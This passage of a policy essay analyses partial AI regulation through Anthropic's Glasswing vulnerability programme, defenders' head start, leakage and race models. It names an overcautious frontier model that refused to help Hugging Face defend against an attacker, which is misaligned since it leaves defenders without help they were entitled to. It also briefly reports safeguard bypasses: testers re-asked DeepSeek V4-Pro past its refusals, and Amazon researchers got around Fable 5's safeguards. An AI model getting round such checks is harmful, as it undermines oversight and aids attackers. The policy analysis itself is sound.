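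Another critic, the security company VulnCheck, went through the ledger and counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed and 1,654 marked as duplicates of flaws that others had reported (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's figure of 629 is higher because it includes every reported flaw for which the maintainer has released a repair, while VulnCheck's includes only findings whose ledger status is "fixed". He also notes that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities. His comparison still supports part of the criticism, since the 94.2% of findings that Anthropic now reports as valid refers only to the 6,376 that outside firms reviewed, about a sixth of the total.

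VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it could trace to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the number could be low either because the flaws were never worth exploiting or because Glasswing is working, since attackers get little use out of a flaw that defenders find and repair first.

### When the followers arrived

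In early June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models comparable to Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. The first partial match came sooner, when Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Mythos Preview's announcement. Defenders could not have predicted that date from the previous Chinese releases. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint British and American test of hacking skill, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

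On September 8, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted fixes for only 202 of the 2,736 open-source flaws in the ledger, or 7%. The large companies in Glasswing had been repairing their own products since April, so the head start probably protected their customers much better than it protected users of volunteer-run software.

Publishing a model's weights permanently ends defenders' head start, and attackers may not need to remove the safeguards. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, it refused a few hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Attacks are also cheap to attempt. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with a closed Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

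A developer that trails the leaders can choose to make the end of defenders' head start less dangerous by reducing its model's hacking skills. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). That reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%.

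### How much patching fits into the lag

Suppose that defenders patch half of the remaining known flaws every three months. After six months, a quarter are still open. After four months, about 40% are. In general,

share still open = (1/2)^(lag / half-life)

where the half-life is the time defenders need to patch half of what remains. Only the ratio of the two matters, so patching twice as fast is worth as much as doubling the lag. That is useful to a government that cannot make followers any slower but can pay people to repair software.

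Three months is probably too optimistic for open-source projects. On May 22, Anthropic knew of 1,499 reported flaws without a patch. By November 2, it had learned of 532 more patches. Even if all of those patches fixed flaws on the May list, 65% of the list would still have been open after more than five months, which means a half-life of at least eight and a half months. The true half-life could be shorter, because some reports were false alarms and Anthropic may have missed some patches.

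| Half-life of known flaws | Still open after 4 months | Still open after 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 16% | 6% |
| 3 months | 40% | 25% |
| 8.5 months | 72% | 61% |

How much an open flaw helps an attacker depends on whether the attack needs one flaw or several. In the middle row, if each flaw is open or closed independently of the others, an attacker who can use any one of a target's ten flaws has a 99% chance of finding one open after four months and a 94% chance after six. The two extra months of lag barely help that target. If the attacker has to combine three particular flaws, the chance that all three are open falls from 6% after four months to under 2% after six. Mythos Preview took full control of a Linux machine by combining several flaws in this way, and repairing some of the flaws can stop such an attack.

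A published patch also protects only the people who install it. If half the users who still lack a patch install it every three months, then 76% of flaws on the average machine are still open after four months and 60% after six, compared with 40% and 25% if everyone installed patches immediately. Meanwhile, attackers can study the patch to find the flaw. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, so keeping the flaw secret until a repair is ready protects people less than it used to. He wants projects to patch and release faster.

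### Who gets early access

A leader that holds a model back has to choose which defenders may use it. Anthropic chose companies whose software many others rely on, which makes sense because a single fix by Microsoft or Apple can protect everybody who installs it. But a bank also runs software of its own, and nobody outside the bank can fix that.

Some obvious defenders had to wait for access to Mythos Preview. In April, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American banks and power plants, had no access, although some other federal agencies did, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). JPMorganChase was a founding partner, but senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe told Reuters they knew of no European financial institution with access. Euro-area finance ministers discussed the matter in early May. They wanted the model for their banks, but Washington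 had so far refused, according to The Next Web's *Europe's finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks*.

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity program, including suppliers of power, water and health care. They reportedly included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. In August, it set up a $35 million fund of usage credits to help open-source developers fix flaws, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one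 of three levels of access.

Expanding access slowly makes sense because each new user is another place the model could leak from. But Anthropic did not impose all the restrictions. According to *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026), the White House reportedly stalled a wider rollout, partly because computing power was scarce. In June, weeks before any follower had a comparable model, the government imposed export controls that made the newest version unavailable to everyone, including defenders. Restricting a leader's model without exempting defenders uses up the head start that regulation is supposed to give them.

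Smaller organizations are the hardest to help. A hospital with no security staff would gain little from access to a powerful model. It needs its suppliers to fix their software, and someone to install the fixes.

### The cryptography disclosures

While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They announced this on December 5, 2026, in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They told the US government before the public, named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. They said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies will switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned.

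Here the leaders took steps 1 to 4 before releasing any model. British officials also backed the companies' warning. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that they had confirmed the discovery as new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use. According to the Financial Times, the work does not break RSA-2048, a standard that online finance relies on.

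Two companies made the discovery independently, which suggests that a third could. If followers lagged by four to seven months, as they have in hacking, they would arrive between April and early July of 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI, which are among the organizations best equipped to replace their encryption, plan to finish doing so at about the same time. Most others will need longer, because they must change every system that uses the old method, and two systems can communicate only if both support the new one. The lag in hacking may not predict the lag in mathematics, and followers know from the announcement that there is something to find. Still, unlike a software maker that has to publish a patch, the companies can protect their secret by saying nothing more.

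### Biology

Software is a favorable case for defenders. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that a few weeks with Mythos may have been enough for the makers of important software, but the open-source figures show that this was true only of some. They are right that biology is harder. Vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems for spotting outbreaks take a long time to build, and perfect protection against pathogens is nearly impossible.

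Western regulators authorized their first Covid-19 vaccines almost 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. Developers could start only once they knew the virus. A government that learns a model can help design pathogens does not know which pathogen someone will choose, so it can prepare only defenses that work against many, such as the universal flu vaccines and broad antiviral drugs that Toner suggests.

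Patching also gives some protection from the first week, whereas a vaccine factory gives none until it opens. Suppose a program of defenses takes 24 months to complete and followers trail the leaders by six months. To finish before the followers catch up, the government must start 18 months before a leader's model shows the dangerous skill. If a rule delays the followers by another six months, the government can start 12 months before. Even a long lag is too short if the government waits for proof of the skill, so earlier warning matters more in biology than in software.

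That warning came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and could not rule out that it would significantly help people with ordinary scientific training make and use biological weapons. In *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, Adler (2025), who had led tests of dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, expected several other developers to follow within months, one of them perhaps with a model that anyone could download. He conceded that Anthropic might have been wrong and that laboratory materials might be a bigger obstacle than knowledge. Toner thought that the buffer for helping novices make known pathogens had already begun. If the lag in biology were the same as in hacking, which AISI warns against assuming, that buffer would have ended by the end of 2025.

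Screening orders for synthetic DNA is quicker to set up than a vaccine program because it needs no new science. Companies that make DNA to order check who is asking for a sequence and whether it belongs to a dangerous pathogen. Screening works regardless of which AI model an attacker uses. But a buyer refused by one company can go to another, so the protection depends largely on the least careful supplier. DNA supply is therefore much closer to a true weakest-link problem than AI development is, and a government that can regulate every DNA supplier on its territory still has to worry about those abroad.

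## When covered developers slow down and others speed up

A customer of a regulated AI company can switch to another supplier, as a buyer of synthetic DNA can. If a rule delays the company's models or makes them refuse more requests, some customers will move to a rival outside the rule, and their payments will help that rival buy computing power. Researchers may leave for a laboratory where they can train larger models, and investors may prefer a company with fewer obligations. If this goes on long enough, the most capable models will come from a developer that the rule doesn't cover. *Displacement* is the movement of activity or risk from covered to uncovered developers because of the rule. It is the main reason to fear that regulating only some developers could do harm.

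### The break-even rule

Suppose a rule cuts the leaders' total hazard over some period from 0.30 to 0.06, and uncovered developers start at 0.20. The rule removes 0.24 inside, so the outsiders' hazard could rise from 0.20 to 0.44 before the gain was gone. Partial coverage pays as long as the hazard it removes inside exceeds the hazard it adds outside. Climate economists call the ratio of the two the leakage rate:

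leakage rate = hazard added outside / hazard removed inside

Without the rule, the total hazard in this example is 0.50 and the chance of a catastrophe is 39%.

| Leakage rate | Outsiders' hazard | Total hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.26 | 23% |
| 25% | 0.26 | 0.32 | 27% |
| 50% | 0.32 | 0.38 | 32% |
| 100% | 0.44 | 0.50 | 39% |
| 150% | 0.56 | 0.62 | 46% |

The outsiders would have to become more than twice as dangerous to cancel the gain in this case, but a much smaller increase would be enough if they caused most of the danger to begin with. If the leaders' hazard falls from 0.10 to 0.02 and the outsiders' hazard starts at 0.40, a one-fifth increase in the outsiders' hazard cancels the gain.

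The share of customers who leave can also differ from the share of hazard that moves with them. Suppose a tenth of the leaders' activity in the first example moves to uncovered developers. At the leaders' old level of danger, that activity would carry a hazard of 0.03, so it would have to be about eight times as dangerous there to cancel the rule's benefit. This calculation assumes that the customers who leave are typical. But a criminal whom a careful company refuses has a stronger reason to leave than an accountant does, so for misuse, a small loss of customers could move most of the risk that the rule was meant to prevent.

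If the danger comes from crossing a threshold, outsiders can undo the rule by speeding up. If the leaders stop *d* months short of the threshold and the outsiders are *L* months behind, the delay disappears once the outsiders reach 1 + L/d times their old speed. In the earlier example with a six-month lag, they needed one and a half times their old speed to cancel a stop 12 months short. For a stop 24 months short, they need only one and a quarter times, so an earlier stop is easier for determined outsiders to undo.

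### One company slows and two race on

Economists had been modeling races for patents since about 1980. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman applied the idea to AI in *Racing to the Precipice*, published in a journal in 2016, and most later models of AI races build on theirs. In their model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain level of skill and chooses how much care to take, and more care slows it down. Only the winner's care affects the chance of disaster. Teams therefore skimp on safety to get ahead, and they skimp more when there are more teams or when each team is more strongly opposed to the others winning.

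The teams in that model make a single choice, and none of them can respond to another's restraint. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks what happens when one company slows down and its rivals adjust. He uses the same stretch of progress and the same 75% risk at full speed as in his earlier paper on pauses, but with three competing companies. Each decides what share of its computing power goes to making models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest. A company's payoff is

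chance that nobody causes a catastrophe × discount for arriving late × (value it keeps in any case + prize × its chance of winning the prize)

A catastrophe at any of the three companies eliminates the payoffs for all of them. The prize is commercial leadership, and a head start improves the odds of winning it. A company one year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance, compared with a third if all three are tied.

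Gan uses these payoffs to calculate how much a month's delay must reduce the hazard before a company will accept it. A company that delays alone gives up some of its chance at the prize and counts only the third of the hazard that its own stake represents, so it would accept the month only if the total hazard fell by at least 0.083. If a common rule delayed all three companies together, none would lose ground, and they would accept the month for a cut of 0.0025, a thirty-third as much. Racing companies put 50% of their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months. Under the common rule that suits them best, they would put almost none of that power into capability research, take 69 months and face a 6% risk. If the rule could add no more than a year, the risk would be 47%.

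The next table gives Gan's results for one company slowing down by itself.

| Research share of the company that slows | Rivals' research share | Risk if it slows alone | Risk if all three do the same | Share of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

A company that almost stops achieves 27% of what a common rule would, but its rivals don't speed up in any of these cases. When the bottom row is converted into hazards, the company that slows cuts its own contribution from 0.46 to about 0.02, and each rival's falls from 0.46 to about 0.41. The leakage rate is therefore roughly minus 20%. The gain is small because two companies are still racing, and because the risk starts so high that removing nearly 40% of the hazard lowers the probability only from 75% to 57%. These results are much more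 consistent with lone restraint achieving little than with it backfiring.

Rivals can also speed up in the model. When one company eases off, the others become likelier to win. The contest between them gets closer to an even one, where an extra month of lead shifts the odds more, and that is a reason to hurry. But they can also already expect more of the prize, so any further gain is smaller in proportion to what a catastrophe would cost them, and that is a reason to relax. Gan finds that, starting from a level race, rivals slow down if

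prize / value each company keeps in any case > N × (N − 2)

where N is the number of companies, and speed up if the ratio is smaller. With two companies the right-hand side is zero, so a rival always slows. With three it is 3, with four it is 8 and with five it is 15. A crowded race is thus much more likely to punish restraint. Gan set the prize at exactly three times the value each company keeps, so a small slowdown by one of his three companies brings no reaction at all, and only a large one makes the others ease off.

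### Audits without speed limits

A rule can require more safety work without limiting speed, as the White House Accord's audits might. Gan finds that racing companies then go faster, which cancels part of the added safety. If every company had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, each would raise its research share from 50% to 75%, all it would have left. The risk would still fall to 54%, slightly lower than if one of the three companies had almost stopped. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

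Better safety research has a similar effect. If each month of research were 25% more productive and companies kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But they would speed up, so the risk would fall only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tries, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk, so audits that make safety work more productive would probably keep most of their benefit.

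In the model, if every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and leave much out, and Gan notes that foreign rivals can read what they publish too. A partial regime could hardly reproduce the model's arrangement, because uncovered developers would read everything without having to publish anything.

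### How far the inputs drive Gan's results

Gan assumed, rather than derived from evidence about companies, that racing companies put half their computing power into research, and he set the strength of the contest to produce that share. If a head start mattered half as much as he supposes, the companies would put 8% of their computing power into research and the risk would be 49%. If it mattered twice as much, they would put in 95% and the risk would be 81%. With two companies instead of three, the share would fall to 11% and the risk would be 53%.

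Gan also tries a risk of 25% at full speed instead of 75%. A common rule then lowers the risk to about 4%, and a company slowing alone demands about seven times as much safety for a month's delay as companies bound together, compared with 33 times in the 75% case. He gives the results of lone restraint only for that case. At risks below about 12%, impatience and the neglect of rivals' losses would be enough to drive the companies past the assumed pace, even without a contest for a prize. The median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are below 12%, though they concern a longer and less frantic path than the one Gan models.

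Gan's model also leaves out most of the ways displacement could happen. Income from customers doesn't enter the payoffs, each company's computing power doubles every six months whatever it does, and there are no foreign rivals, so only the lead can change. A slow company that also lost customers and investors would fall further behind than the model allows, and its rivals would have more to spend.

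### When companies would slow down by themselves

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask whether profit could make rivals hold back without any rule. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance. A safety threshold, the level of capability that people can currently handle, rises at a steady rate slower than the firms' top speed. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold, but the risk grows the further that firm goes above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

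Racing in this model means advancing at top speed, and pacing means advancing exactly as fast as the safety threshold. Which of them happens depends on how the hazard from racing compares with two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − g) × (α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g) × α

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a share of top speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. The lower cutoff is the profit growth each firm gives up when both pace. If the hazard is below it, both firms do better by racing, even if they trust each other. The upper cutoff is the profit growth a firm gives up by pacing while its rival races. If the hazard is above it, a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival doesn't, so they won't both keep racing. Between the cutoffs, each firm would match its rival's choice to pace or race.

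With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh consider a hazard of 0.9 and a small leader that slows down while its rival never does. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. Slowing down gives it a short safe interval, but it loses the lead. If the rival would pace after catching up, the same slowdown begins a permanently safe arrangement, and the leader earns more than it would by racing.

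Regulating only some developers often resembles the case where the rival never slows, because the uncovered developer hasn't promised to slow down. It may still have reasons to hold back, but the leader can't count on them. Anthropic's policy of delaying only if close rivals are careful too is sensible between the cutoffs, but two companies that both follow it could keep racing indefinitely.

Pacing is easier when safety research is faster and firms are more patient. A higher hazard also makes it easier, but only because firms cooperate when the danger is great. Firms consider only their own lost profits, so a disaster that killed millions of people but left a firm's business intact would not affect its choice. The two economists note that firms would find it easier to pace if they bore some of society's losses, and a liability law could make them do so.

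Pacing gets harder when rivals cannot see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's internal model becomes public only after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races builds up a lead during the lag, and keeps it even if the other firm starts racing once it discovers the deception. If the hazard is high enough, pacing can last however long the lag is, and if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails even with no lag. Between these levels, pacing can last only if the lag is no longer than some maximum. With the numbers above, a discount rate of 3 and a hazard that stays constant above the threshold, that maximum is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example through evaluators who work inside the company.

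Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that teams take more risks the more they know about one another's capabilities. Each team in their model chooses only once, so a team that learns a rival is just behind has a reason to cut corners and no chance to bargain. Today's AI companies are more like firms that can watch one another and respond over months. Transparency could still hurt if it revealed a close race to a company that had no intention of slowing down.

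### Rules that bind the wrong layer

Displacement can also happen between companies that work on the same product, such as one that trains a general model and another that adapts it for hospitals or banks. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models the two as partners who share the revenue. The developer invests in safety first, and the adapter then adds more. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both.

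A small example with their equations shows how a minimum can backfire. Suppose revenue is twice the final level of safety, the companies split it equally, and adding an amount x of safety costs a company x²/2. With no rule, each adds 1, the product reaches a safety level of 2, and each company earns 1.5. Now suppose the regulator requires only the adapter to deliver a level of 1.8. The developer can stop investing in safety, because the adapter must reach 1.8 anyway. The developer's profit rises to 1.8, the adapter's falls to 0.18, and the product's safety level falls from 2 to 1.8.

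The minimum does this damage only between 1.5 and 2. Below 1.5, the developer earns more by carrying on as before. Above 2, the final product must be safer than the unregulated one, although the adapter pays for nearly all of the safety. Minimums for both companies work better. If the developer must reach 1.1 and the adapter 2.2, the product is safer than with no rule and each company earns more, about 1.6. Each had been investing too little because the other took half the reward, and the rule commits both to investing more.

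Laufer and colleagues find the backfiring effect across a wide range of settings, provided that the developer would have invested something in safety and the adapter would have made a profit. In one of their numerical examples, with three adapters in different fields, a minimum safety standard for the adapters alone makes the products in two of the fields less safe. They treat safety as a single quantity that either the developer or the adapter can supply. This fits biased or inaccurate answers better than the risk of an AI system escaping control, which a hospital's software supplier could do little to reduce.

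The American state laws mostly bind the developers of large models, so they avoid this mistake. But it could occur where the general model comes from a foreign open-weight developer and a government can regulate only the companies that adapt it. Strict duties on those companies would be more useful than lax ones, from which the original developer might learn only how little it needed to do.

### Carbon leakage as a comparison

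The best-studied case of displacement is greenhouse gas emissions. If Europe puts a price on carbon and other regions don't, steel and cement makers may move production abroad. Also, when Europe burns less coal and oil, their world price falls, and others burn more.

Economic models forecast an effect well below break-even. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion combined the results of 25 of these modeling studies in 2014 and found leakage rates mostly between 5% and 25%, with an average of 14%. Where the policy included a charge on the carbon content of imports, the average was 6%. In the example at the start of this section, a leakage rate of 14% would raise the outsiders' hazard from 0.20 to 0.23 and the chance of catastrophe from 23% to about 25%.

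Evidence from actual policies is more mixed. In a 2019 study of trade in European manufactured goods, Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan found no evidence that the EU's carbon market had caused leakage. But a 2012 study by Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr found leakage under the Kyoto Protocol, which bound only some countries to emission targets. Countries with targets cut their domestic emissions by about 7%, but the emissions caused by what they consumed did not fall, because they imported more. The European result may partly reflect a light burden on industry, since carbon prices were low for much of that period and governments gave exposed industries many of their permits free. The result is therefore reassuring about AI laws that mostly require documents, but less informative about a rule that stopped the leading developers for a year.

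Several features of AI make the comparison uncertain. Customers could move much faster, since a software company can sometimes switch to another model in an afternoon, while a steel company needs years to build a plant abroad. But computing power, which export controls restrict, limits how many of them uncovered developers can serve, and no such control keeps cement out of unregulated countries. A version of the price effect also applies to chips, whose price would fall for everyone still allowed to buy them if the leading companies bought fewer. Finally, a ton of carbon does the same harm wherever it comes from, but a query to a careless developer's model may be far more dangerous than one to a careful developer's.

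### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government created something close to an experiment by removing the leading company's best models from the market. Anthropic introduced Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos model, on June 9. Three days later, to comply with US export controls, it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered even the company's own foreign employees but none of its other models.

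According to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), the government imposed the restrictions because researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, reported that they had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to discover software flaws. The government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. Fable 5 became available to the public again after 18 days, but Mythos 5 returned only for American organizations that the government had approved.

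Anthropic disputed the reason for the order. It had seen the technique used to find only a few minor, already known flaws, and it wrote that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any special technique. Anthropic is an interested party, but if it was right, the order removed very little hazard, and the harm from even slight displacement would have outweighed the benefit.

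Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 one day after the shutdown. Its founder, Tang Jie, called the American restrictions "deeply regrettable" and pointed out that his own model was fully open, according to Shen (2026), *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*. Such a model takes longer than a day to train, so the shutdown could at most have affected when Z.ai released it. Zhipu's shares rose, and Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Shen that "the market immediately understood the opening that Anthropic just created". Developers and businesses around the world began to reconsider their reliance on American models, though Shen does not say how many switched.

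Customers who lost Fable 5 still had good American substitutes in Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *当Fable 5全球下架，GLM 5.2逼近Opus 4.8“意义重大*, an article by 赵 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 74.4 on a test of long programming tasks, compared with 75.1 for Opus 4.8 and 72.6 for GPT-5.5. On a harder test, GLM-5.2 scored 13 and Opus 4.8 scored 26. Many users would have lost little by switching to the Chinese model, but also little by staying with an American company. Displacement is probably stronger when a rule restricts all the leading developers at once than when it restricts only one developer's newest models.

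James (2026) reported in *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* that by the end of June, GLM-5.2 led the rankings of open-weight models and ran on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Controls on American chips would therefore not necessarily stop such a model from taking in displaced customers, though they may limit how many it can serve.

OpenAI was the rival best placed to benefit from the shutdown, but it responded cautiously. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told employees that the company had strongly urged the government to remember that building AI takes talent from all over the world, according to the Wallstreetcn article. The order had locked Anthropic's foreign staff out of its best models, which gave researchers an obvious reason to leave, though there is no sign yet that many have. OpenAI did not speed ahead, because two weeks after the shutdown the government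 had it restrict GPT-5.6.

### Users were already moving

Usage figures don't establish how many customers the shutdown displaced. OpenRouter is a service through which software developers reach many companies' models. In the week of September 7 to 13, its users processed 61.2 trillion tokens with Chinese models and 21.8 trillion with American ones, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Chinese models had then led for 20 weeks in a row, so the streak began in late April, about six weeks before Anthropic switched anything off.

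Price is a likelier explanation than regulation. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that open-weight models handled 56% of the tokens passing through a similar service run by the web company Vercel in August, while the average price per token fell by 23%. Neither service represents the whole market, since big companies often buy directly from developers, and tokens measure volume, not how capable or dangerous the use is. An uncovered developer that is already cheaper may gain customers whatever governments do, so attributing all of that growth to a rule would overstate the leakage rate.

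Some users' moves to other developers may even make people safer. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against an attacker in July after a commercial frontier model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). A defender who switches to an open model does not add to the hazard from uncovered developers. The episode is still evidence against safeguards that refuse too much, because they drive away people whose work the leading developers should want to support.

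### When a covered developer lowers its own guard

Covered developers can also create more risk in response to events outside the rule. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets safeguards for its most capable models, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

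For misuse, the clause makes sense only if the rival's model is about as capable as OpenAI's, since criminals could then use the rival's anyway. There is almost no reason to apply it to loss of control, because a poorly safeguarded system at one company does not make a second one any safer.

Such a clause can add more hazard than the careless release that triggers it. In the opening example, the rule cuts the total hazard from 0.50 to 0.26. Suppose an outsider's reckless release adds 0.05, and the covered companies respond by relaxing until their own hazard climbs from 0.06 to 0.15. The total rises to 0.40, and nearly two thirds of the increase comes from the covered companies.

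California's law may not prevent leading developers from relaxing their safeguards after a rival's release, because it lets developers decide most of what goes into their required safety plans. A company whose plan includes an escape clause could use it and still be following the plan. A law that specified the safeguards would require leading developers to keep them after a rival's release, but it would do so even when the safeguards no longer did any good.

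## How partial rules draw in other developers

Developers that a rule doesn't cover may also respond to it by becoming more careful. Precautions may be worth more to them once their rivals have taken some, or customers and governments may come to expect all developers to do what the covered ones already do. *Tipping* occurs when enough participants adopt a practice to make it worthwhile for the rest. Where this happens, a partial rule also leads developers it doesn't cover to take precautions.

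### When one firm's precautions bring in another

Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, worked out the conditions for tipping, using the example of airlines deciding whether to screen luggage for bombs. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags still runs a risk, because airlines rarely have time to check bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 began its journey in Malta, and nobody inspected the bag at Frankfurt or at Heathrow.

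Suppose two firms each risk a loss L. A firm without precautions causes the loss to itself with probability p and to the other firm with probability q. Precautions cost c and remove both dangers. If the other firm is careful, precautions save a firm an expected loss of pL, so it takes them when c is below pL. If the other firm is careless, the loss strikes anyway with probability q. A firm's own precautions help only in the remaining cases, so they are worth p(1 − q)L.

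With L = 1,000, p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, the two limits are 100 and 80. If precautions cost 90, a firm can expect to pay the following amounts in precautions and losses combined.

| | Other firm is careful | Other firm is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 90 | 290 |
| Firm is careless | 100 | 280 |

Each firm does best by matching the other. Two careless firms lose 280 each, and either would lose 290 by taking precautions alone. Once a rule makes one firm take precautions, the other loses 90 if it does the same and 100 if it doesn't, so it takes them voluntarily. A fine of slightly more than 10 is enough to move the first firm, and the second needs no fine.

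With more firms, a rule may have to bind several before the others follow. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, call the smallest group that is enough the "minimum critical coalition" and show that it is also the cheapest to win over. Suppose there are five firms and each careless one has a 20% chance of harming each of the others. The value of precautions to a firm then falls from 100 if the other four are careful to 80 if one is careless, 64 if two are, 51 if three are and 41 if all four are.

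| Cost of precautions | Firms that a rule must bind before the rest follow |
|---|---|
| 45 | 1 |
| 60 | 2 |
| 70 | 3 |
| 90 | 4 |
| More than 100 | The rest never follow |

At a cost of 90, one firm that stays careless whatever happens is enough to stop every uncovered firm from taking care, but at a cost of 45 it makes no difference. This weakest-link effect on incentives could matter when nobody can influence some of the uncovered developers.

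### Where tipping fails

If precautions cost more than pL, a firm prefers to be careless even when the other firm is careful. At a cost of 150, each firm in the first example would pay 150 if both took precautions and 280 if neither did. But when a rule binds only one of them, the other pays just 100 by staying careless, so it has no reason to take precautions. The partial rule still lowers the two firms' combined cost from 560 to 450, even without tipping the other firm into taking precautions. A rule for both would lower it to 300. Under the partial rule, the bound firm pays 350 and will complain, with reason, that its rival is getting a free ride.

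One infected computer can infect all the others on its network, so the value of protecting one computer approaches zero as the number of unprotected ones grows. Kunreuther and Heal also describe the opposite case, in which protection by some people makes others less careful. If everybody else is vaccinated against a disease that spreads only between people, the last person gains nothing from being vaccinated.

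Partial rules are unlikely to set off this kind of tipping when an AI catastrophe would harm every developer equally. If each careless developer has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, and the loss to each developer is L, precautions are worth p(1 − p)^k × L to a developer with k careless rivals. With five developers, a 10% risk each and a loss of 1,000, precautions are worth 66 if all the rivals are careless and 100 if none are. With a 1% risk each and a loss of 10,000, the values are 96 and 100. Unless the danger from rivals is very high, their precautions hardly change what a developer gains from its own.

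Liability would strengthen the incentive. If each firm in the two-firm example had to pay for the damage it did to the other, it would take precautions at any cost below 300. Kunreuther and Heal note that establishing in court who caused a loss may be slow and expensive. Identifying the bag that destroyed Pan Am 103, for example, took many months of forensic work.

The stronger inducements for AI developers to take care are probably commercial and political. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that airlines that screen could refuse passengers and bags from airlines that don't, so that careless airlines lose business. A careless AI developer might likewise lose customers, chips or access to a market. In the model, this penalizes carelessness directly and can work even where the fear of catastrophe is too weak to make developers careful.

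### What people do in experiments

In the two-firm example, careful and careless outcomes are both stable, and the payoffs alone don't determine which one people will reach. In 1990, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published an experiment on this with 107 students in seven groups of 14 to 16. In each of ten rounds, every student chose a number from 1 to 7 to represent effort. A student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each point of the group's lowest number, minus 10 cents for each point of their own number. Each student earned $1.30 if everybody chose 7 and 70 cents if everybody chose 1, but a student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

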